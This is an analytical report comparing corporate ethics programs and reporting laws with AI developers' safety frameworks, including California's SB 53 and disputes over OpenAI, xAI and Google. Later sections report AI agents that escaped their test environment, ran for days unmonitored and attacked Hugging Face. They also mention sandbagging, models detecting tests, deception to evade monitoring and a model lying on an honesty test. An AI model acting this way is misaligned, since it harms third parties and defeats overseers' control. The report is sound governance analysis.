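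The link to hidden hazards is weak. Of the reports, 54.9 percent concerned human resources, 8.1 percent workplace safety and 0.7 percent accounting, the subject for which Congress had required the systems. The remaining categories were business integrity, misuse of company assets and unclassified reports. There was no category for product safety. Engineers may have reported dangerous products under another category, or they may have thought, like Talcott at Dow Corning, that they should raise technical worries with technical colleagues.

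A hotline also has to work. Soltes sent nearly 250 companies four inquiries about possible misconduct, concerning false accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. At one company in five he met an obstacle such as a disconnected telephone line or an email address that bounced, but more than 90 percent responded in good time. A prompt reply doesn't guarantee an investigation. Soltes quotes a manager at ADT, a security-systems company, who found that at least seven calls over two years had pointed to the same theft. The theft cost the company more than $100,000, and the manager thought that properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

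Fear of retaliation keeps many employees from calling hotlines. In a 2010 study of American corporate frauds, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that 82 percent of employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. Their cases were unusually public, so the figure can't be applied to everyone who calls a hotline, but their colleagues will have noticed what happened. Anonymity offers some protection, but 13 percent of the companies in Soltes's research explicitly discouraged it, and those companies were more likely to have recent regulatory violations.

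U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption research center, reports that a 2019 European Union directive requires organizations with 50 or more staff to set up internal channels and policies to protect whistleblowers. The directive covers breaches of product-safety law, whereas the hotline rule in the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers accounting and auditing.

### Checkers whom the company doesn't choose

Under all the conditions so far, the company controls what outsiders learn. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed that. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit an annual audit of their air and water pollution to the state regulator. Before the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees ($480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently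 not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. Over two years they did four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so that the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
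3. They sent technicians from engineering colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors by accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the technicians rechecked a sample of plants in both groups so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

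Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it. The technicians found 59 percent of the plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

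Pollution had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations, about six months after the last audits. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is consistent with how the regulator behaved. It rarely ordered a closure or cut off a plant's electricity for a small violation, but often did so when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. With those readings capped, the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

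The four changes were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Auditors reported much more pollution once the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments mattered, but the researchers did not randomize them separately. Two years is also a short time. Over a longer period, the technicians who repeated the readings might have begun colluding with the auditors.

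Independent auditing seems to help when auditors have a fact to check and companies face a penalty for failing. Under Responsible Care, outside certification had no measurable effect at the American chemical plants, where auditors confirmed that a company had a management system. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors had to report measurements, someone else repeated them, and a regulator that could close a plant read the results.

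The Gujarat evidence is the closest of any on these conditions to a hidden product risk, because the plants knew things about their pollution that the regulator couldn't see. In a comparable scheme for infusion pumps, a regulator would take pumps at random from hospitals, send them to laboratories the maker had not chosen, and retest a fifth of them. But the auditors in Gujarat knew which pollutants to look for. An independent laboratory will pass a pump with a hidden battery fault unless someone outside the company thinks to run the pump for a year and measure its battery.

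### A legal duty to tell the regulator

Reporting laws address this by requiring companies to disclose what they find. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. If the company is unsure, it may investigate first, ordinarily for no more than 10 working days. The commission's rules also allow about five days for information to get from an employee who could appreciate its importance to the person responsible for reporting, so a company can't defend itself by saying that its test laboratory never passed the information on.

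The infusion-pump maker would answer to the FDA instead. It would generally have 30 days to report a malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

In November 2023, a jury convicted two executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire. They were the first individuals criminally convicted under the reporting requirement of the Consumer Product Safety Act. The executives ran companies that sold the dehumidifiers, made by the Chinese manufacturer Gree, in the United States. Prosecutors said the two had known of the fires for at least six months before anyone told the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Congress passed the act in 1972, so for the previous half century executives had little reason to fear prison for failing to report a hazard.

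Besides following the five-day rule that General Motors broke, carmakers must regularly send the federal regulator counts of deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, whether or not they believe a car is defective. This duty comes from a 2000 law passed after deaths from Firestone tires, and it doesn't depend on the judgment that GM's engineers got wrong. Yet it didn't protect the Cobalt's drivers. The regulator's staff considered investigating the car's airbags in 2007 and 2010 and decided against it both times. Mandatory reporting can still fail if the regulator is as slow as the company to recognize a pattern.

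These duties directly address hidden hazards, but their effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the defects that companies would have concealed without them. They may also give employees a reason to avoid writing things down, if a memo triggers a reporting deadline.

### What directors must ask about

Knowledge of product hazards often stays with engineers and middle managers because no one above them is required to ask about the hazards. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court gave directors a reason to ask. Blue Bell, a Texas company that made only ice cream, had recalled all its products in 2015 after listeria bacteria contaminated them and three people died. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that the board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report on food safety, and no regular discussion of it, even while managers were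 receiving warnings from inspectors and test results.

A lower court dismissed the suit, partly because Blue Bell had manuals, audits and government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court revived it, holding that the *Caremark* duty requires directors to try in good faith to set up a board-level system for monitoring food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company with one product. Complying with regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. The case settled for $60 million. In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's board and aircraft safety, and Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

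When a board has to hear about safety at every meeting, managers have a deadline for gathering information, and the engineer's report can reach the directors. But directors are liable for breaching this duty only if they acted in bad faith, so even a monitoring system that works badly can protect them. Any damages go to the company rather than to injured customers. The argument for liability is also strongest when a company depends on one product. Implants brought Dow Corning at most 1 percent of its revenue, so its directors could have argued that implants were not mission critical.

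### The danger of box-ticking

Critics of compliance programs argue that adding to them makes matters worse. They say each new course or certificate gives lawyers a record to show prosecutors, while employees learn to click through and the ethics office counts completions because they are easy to count. Soltes cites legal scholars who suspect that many systems exist only on paper. Kaptein's finding that frequent communication adds nothing once the role of managers is taken into account is consistent with this criticism, as is the harm Treviño and colleagues found where employees believed the program existed to protect their bosses. Boeing's anti-fraud program, which prosecutors imposed and later found inadequate, shows that a legal order alone does not produce a working program.

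But the complaint can go too far. Soltes found that most companies answered him promptly, and he concluded that critics overstate how often companies disregard allegations. The Gujarat audits were a box-ticking exercise until the researchers changed who chose the auditors and what they earned, and the improved version required no additional paperwork from plants. A requirement seems to be useful rather than empty when someone checks the result against something the company doesn't control. A count of completed courses doesn't provide that check, and neither does a count of hotline reports if a manager can raise it by putting up posters.

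### The conditions ranked

The table ranks the conditions by how strong the evidence is that they improve conduct. Ranking them by relevance to hidden hazards would change the order, because only the legal duties near the bottom were written with such hazards in mind.

| Rank | Condition | Best evidence | Bearing on hidden product risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside checkers whom the company neither chooses nor pays | A randomized experiment at 473 plants, with repeat measurements | Close, if the checkers know what to measure |
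| 2 | Managers who follow and enforce the code | Many surveys that agree, mostly of perceptions, and a few small experiments | Indirect; they may be readier to hear bad news |
| 3 | Targets and pay that don't reward breaches | A laboratory experiment on minor cheating | Plausible but untested |
| 4 | A reporting channel that employees use | Records from more than 1,000 companies, linked to later lawsuits and fines | Unclear; the records have no product-safety category |
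| 5 | Ethics built into daily work | Surveys of executives and of employees at six companies | Indirect; strongest where a safety check can stop a shipment |
| 6 | A clear code, well explained | One large survey of perceptions; experiments found little difference between versions | Weak |
| 7 | A legal duty to report defects | Statutes and individual cases, with no good measure of the effect | Direct |
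| 8 | A directors' duty to monitor safety | Court decisions since 2019, with no good measure of the effect | Direct, mainly where the product is central to the business |

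## How do AI developers' safety frameworks compare with codes of ethics?

A safety framework is usually more specific than a code of ethics, and California can fine a large AI developer that violates its own framework. But the developer still sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. It may also not know what its product can do, which was much less of a problem for makers of cars and implants.

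### From a test to a release decision

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. For each danger, such as a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer describes a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which it has to respond. Testers can't ask the model to help build a real weapon, so they give it substitute tasks, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure.

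If the results suggest that the model has reached the threshold, the developer needs safeguards. It might block certain requests, restrict who can use the model, protect the model's files better against theft, or delay the release. Someone then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and decide whether to release the model.

This rule resembles the one suggested earlier for engineers who see a test result outside the design limits. Both set the response to a measurement before anyone knows the result. A clear threshold gives a committee two weeks from launch less room to argue about what a bad result means.

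### One threshold at OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, with two thresholds for each (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

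In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, uses nearly the same test for its highest tier of cyber risk. A model also reaches that tier if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

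OpenAI's staff run a set of tests before deploying a model. The scores that would signal a new tier are fixed in advance. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI therefore also considers experts' attempts to misuse the model, advice from specialists and sometimes tests by outside organizations. It then makes what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

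Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the framework gives no outsider a veto.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI had warned earlier that Astra might reach it, and then ran more tests. The finding didn't forbid a release but required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI judged whether they were strong enough.

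OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the framework, which largely dated from 2023. But the September announcement about Astra still relied on the April 2025 version. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue.

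OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework by the end of November, although its practices had changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, describes one safety review before employees can use a model that has been in research, and another before customers get it. The company also trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but does not make clear when such a review is compulsory. Until OpenAI publishes a new framework, outsiders can compare its conduct only with the old one and a series of blog posts.

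### What 12 frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI, scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with a median of 18 percent.

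A company would score 54 percent, triple the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 companies had committed to on each criterion. For example, suppose one company scores 80 percent for its risk officer and zero for internal audits, while another scores zero for its risk officer and 60 percent for internal audits. With equal weights, they average 40 and 30 percent, but a company that copied the better practice on each would score 70 percent. A company can't easily call these commitments impractical, since at least one competitor has already made each of them.

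| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow established practices from other industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. It is often unclear who could veto a release.

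Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. This vagueness weakens a threshold, much as a general statement about customer safety weakens a code.

The scores measure written commitments rather than conduct, and a company might do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they based their criteria on a standard that one of them had helped write. A developer that rejects the comparison with nuclear power could fairly dispute the low totals, but it would have more trouble dismissing the comparison with its competitors.

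The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also treats the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain. There is little evidence on how well most safeguards work in practice. Pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

### What California's law adds

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework on their websites. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, the framework must cover how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems and governs itself internally. The developer must review the framework every year. According to the text of the law published by CounselStack, the developer must also send a state agency summaries of its assessments of the risks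 from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to learn about those models.

Under California's SB 53, a developer must follow its own safety framework. An analysis by the California Legislature lists failure to do so among the grounds for a civil penalty. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The law also bans materially false statements about compliance, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

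A code of ethics rarely has this kind of legal force. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a company with a good compliance program may pay a smaller fine for a crime, but breaking the code isn't itself an offense. The penalty in SB 53 is modest, however. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The framework rules apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

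Penalizing companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. The attorney general can check whether a developer kept a commitment to stop training when a model passes a stated score, but a breach is almost impossible to prove if the developer committed only to considering a pause. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

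SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only under narrower conditions. Legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

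In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident didn't meet the law's threshold for a report. By comparison, a maker of household goods must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wanted a tougher one.

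Employees get some protection for reporting dangers or violations, but according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, this protection covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. A researcher who notices something alarming outside her job may not qualify. Talcott, the materials engineer who objected to Dow Corning's implants, might not have qualified under a similar rule.

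California can also use older laws. In November 2026, the attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state called the company's safety promises deceptive, and OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state wins, a developer's safety claims could expose it to consequences beyond the $1 million penalties.

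### Europe, New York and Illinois

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage what the act calls systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code therefore sets a minimum for what a company's framework must contain, whereas SB 53 mostly leaves the thresholds to the developer.

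New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes duties similar to California's but generally gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. An Illinois law requires audits. California requires a developer to disclose the role of outside evaluators only if it used any, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025).

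### One document for regulators and another for the company

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of these laws. It is the company's official framework in California and a public summary of the fuller document that the EU requires. OpenAI still sets out its own approach, including anything that goes beyond the law, in the Preparedness Framework.

The two documents differ in substance. The regulatory document covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It has three tiers rather than the other document's two thresholds, and it includes harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and hasn't set tiers for it. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory.

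OpenAI's legal department decides which changes to the regulatory document are necessary and oversees them. It presents major changes to a board committee, and OpenAI must publish them with reasons within 30 days. Lawyers also drafted most corporate codes, but requiring reasons improves on many of those codes because readers can see when a company has weakened a promise.

Anthropic made a similar split in December 2025. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in 2026, remains voluntary. A company can therefore make ambitious promises without risking a fine each time it falls short, but the promises people quote most may fall outside the framework the state can enforce. Lying about the voluntary document can still break the law, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages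 catastrophic risk.

### Frameworks and codes compared

| | Code of ethics | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Often exact about gifts and expenses, general about product safety | Names dangers and thresholds, but is often vague about acceptable risk and vetoes |
| Publicity | Often public, though written for employees | Public; regulators may get more detail |
| Legal force | Mostly indirect, through lighter treatment of other offenses | In California, a penalty for breaking the framework itself |
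| Whom it binds | Managers and employees | The company, and in practice the leaders who approve training and release |
| Who checks | The ethics officer and internal auditors | Staff advisers, the board, invited evaluators and, for some reports, the state |

Safety frameworks and codes of ethics are enforced differently because they bind different people. If a purchasing manager takes a bribe, the ethics officer can investigate and the company can fire him. But if a chief executive approves a release that the safety framework forbids, nobody who reports to him can discipline him. Only the board or the state can, so the board matters more for enforcing a safety framework than for enforcing rules on employees, such as an expense policy.

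Developers have begun to give outsiders more access to their systems. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators will get access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will study monitoring and alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developer.

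This is much closer inspection than most ethics programs allow, and it gives evaluators a chance to find failures that OpenAI didn't anticipate. But OpenAI chose the four organizations, whereas plants under the new system in the Gujarat experiment could not choose their auditors. Goodfire's work is also mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings.

### A hazard that the developer hasn't found

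Most of the companies described earlier had evidence of a hazard in their files. Ford had crash tests, GM had torque measurements and Dow Corning had a memo on ruptures. A better code might have helped that evidence reach someone who could act on it. An AI developer may have no such evidence, because it trains a model on data instead of specifying each thing the model can do.

Developers have to discover a model's abilities by testing, and tests can miss them. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of tests as a minimum, since better tools or more skillful prompting may bring out more. It also lists "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, as a subject for research. A battery can't deliberately underperform on a test, although it may pass a short one and fail a year later.

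Rare behavior is hard to catch in testing, even if the model acts the same way in tests as it does in use. Suppose a model attempts an unauthorized attack in one of every 10,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 10 percent chance of seeing an attempt. If customers then give the model a million tasks, it will attempt about 100 attacks.

Honesty is not enough to expose hidden risks, because an employee can follow every rule about speaking up and still have nothing to report if nobody has found the danger. A safety framework therefore has to require the company to look for dangers as well as respond to them, but most of the 12 companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

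A developer can be at fault for not knowing about a risk, however. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* recounts OpenAI's claim that it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, but alleges that the company had ignored or missed earlier signs. If the allegation is right, part of the problem was closer to GM's handling of the stalling cars. A developer can also find a dangerous capability and not disclose it. That would be a hidden product risk in the ordinary sense, and the earlier evidence would apply directly.

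### Which findings carry over

AI developers' safety frameworks share a weakness with GM's safety principle, which had no effect until someone decided that safety was at issue. A framework's strictest safeguards apply only after someone judges that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI reduces this risk by sometimes treating a model as over the threshold when it can't rule that out. Without such a rule, ambiguous results make release more likely.

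The expense of safeguards adds to the pressure on that judgment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

Like NASA's engineers, who kept revising what counted as acceptable damage, AI developers change their thresholds as models approach them. Sometimes they have learned that the old threshold measured the wrong thing, but they may also just want to release the model. Stelling and colleagues found that developers had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. Publishing a reason for each change would help outsiders judge why it was made.

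Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, is the closest earlier parallel to SB 53's approach because its members also set their own targets. If a state checks only whether a developer followed its own procedures, it could achieve as little as the program's outside auditors did. SB 53 has more force than Responsible Care had because developers can be fined for breaking their frameworks, but the fine doesn't make them set demanding targets.

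Most of the surveys and experiments on ethics codes concerned matters such as gifts and expenses, so they are of little use in predicting whether an executive will delay a model that was very expensive to train. Researchers cannot easily repeat the surveys for safety frameworks, because only a dozen or so companies have one, and companies without one differ from them in many other ways.

The Gujarat result should apply to AI developers if outsiders have something reliable to measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed common capability thresholds for the industry and would require proof of adequate safeguards before a model crosses one. They argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind competitors, but did not specify how the standards would be enforced.

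OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is harder to use for this than chimney emissions, which an auditor in Gujarat could measure with a probe and compare with a legal limit. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI published because they came from its internal code.

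## Have AI developers done what their frameworks say?

AI developers have sometimes followed their safety frameworks, but in most of the disputed cases the developer itself decided what the rule meant and whether it applied. OpenAI took its most cautious steps of 2026 after its models attacked another company, so its framework was not the only reason for them.

Several of the allegations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that campaigns for stricter rules on AI companies. The companies' documents are better evidence of what they promised, and in one case the wording is weaker than one would expect from the accusation.

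### The safeguards OpenAI said it didn't owe

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when the company uses a model at that level internally on a large scale. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding what it is doing.

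OpenAI argued that this standard did not apply, rather than claiming to have met it. It was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. In a note in the card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

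Those three words appear in the framework, but in the column that describes the risk. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, has no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, interpreted the framework to mean that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards. That interpretation came ten months before the dispute, so neither side's arguments influenced it, but the "probably" suggests that the text was not entirely clear.

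Another passage in the framework counts against OpenAI, because it lists a model's lack of autonomy among the claims the company could make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore have made this argument in the report, where its Safety Advisory Group would have had to assess it, instead of using it as a reason to skip the report.

The evidence on the model's autonomy was mixed. OpenAI said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on substitute tests and that its internal experts agreed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). *Model Evaluation*, by the outside testing company Irregular, supports this. The model completed none of the company's multistage attack scenarios and failed to adapt when its early assumptions proved wrong. But the system card reports that American government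 testers saw the model produce new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work.

OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It had rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it couldn't reliably measure that either. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to both, the safeguards would have been required.

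The Midas Project alleged that the release violated California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and it is the only body known to have judged the question before the release. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

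### Did the July models reach the top threshold?

OpenAI's framework says that if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Several safety experts thought that the two models that attacked Hugging Face in July had reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). One of the models was still unreleased.

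Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the framework's threshold. But he acknowledged that the test for finding unknown flaws covers flaws "of all severity levels", and that the attack might not have included the most severe kind. The alternative test, a novel attack on a well-defended target, is closer to what happened. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold, but said that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and that a board committee was overseeing the review.

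The attack also weakened the argument OpenAI had made in February, because these models had operated for days without human direction. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's change of corporate structure, quotes the company's admission that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Stronger misalignment safeguards in February might have extended monitoring to evaluations, or they might have covered only the staff's everyday use of the models.

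In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It had not updated it when it designated Astra as Critical on September 1, 2026, four days after restarting its largest training run. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards instead of drawing them from an existing standard.

OpenAI could reply that the framework requires it to specify safeguards but not in any particular place, and that its public posts had described isolated testing, restricted network access, stronger encryption and more monitoring. This may satisfy the rule as written. But a company that writes the standard after building the model can fit the standard to whatever safeguards it has ready, and it already has a reason to want those safeguards to pass.

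### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a September complaint by the Midas Project that OpenAI had not assigned any of the framework's risk tiers in the system cards for its next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish assessments, the foundation of its approach.

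OpenAI promised to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reporting. It did not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every category. A court might find that the company kept its promise, because it reserved the right to decide what was practicable.

The complaint is weakest on cybersecurity, where readers can work out the missing tier: OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, and the definition of Critical nearly matches that of the top tier. The complaint is strongest on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no category for that risk, so its assessments are no substitute. OpenAI states in the governance document that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of that risk, so an estimate should exist, and the public had good reason to want to see it after the events of July.

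### A number at xAI and a week at Google

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, published a much more exact rule. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the Midas Project's account of it. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, the company could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent.

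xAI explained that the model was for coding, so the threshold did not apply. As Gallagher describes the rule, it had no exception for coding models, and she argues that losing control is a greater danger when a model acts on a user's behalf. Her argument has some force, since a programmer may not notice that a model has lied about testing its code. A weak coding model may also be too limited to do much damage, but xAI could have written that exception into the rule a week earlier.

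xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, just under the limit. The company may have made the model more honest, or it may have trained the model until it passed this particular test. A single score can't distinguish between the two. The limit was also generous, since a model could lie in almost half of the test's cases and still pass.

The dispute at Google was over what counts as a new model. Google's framework commits it to new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on each problem. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

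When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said further evaluations had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

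The inference is plausible but unproven. Extra thinking time could explain part of the jump in the score, because the mode has it and the model it is compared with doesn't. But the commitment depends on performance, whatever the cause, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase. Google's second answer suggests it tested the update. If so, the main failure was that the public learned about the tests only because someone asked twice.

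### Warnings that OpenAI's executives set aside

Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can raise concerns about violations or about how OpenAI implements it. The company promises to "track and appropriately investigate" reported violations.

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported this in an article reprinted by DT Next. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognized "a need to move faster" on security.

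The messages are stronger evidence than the employees' memories would be, but the employees are anonymous and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. It is unclear whether the employees used the formal procedure for raising concerns. If they didn't, OpenAI may have kept its written promise while ignoring the warning.

These employees had done what a code of ethics requires of an engineer by recognizing a hazard and reporting it in writing to people with the authority to act. A better hotline would not have helped, because the executives had already heard the concern and put the schedule first.

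OpenAI's technical staff also had chances to stop the tests. Not For Private Gain reports that on June 27 the company's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to the cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". NASA's engineers had reasoned similarly about their eroded seals.

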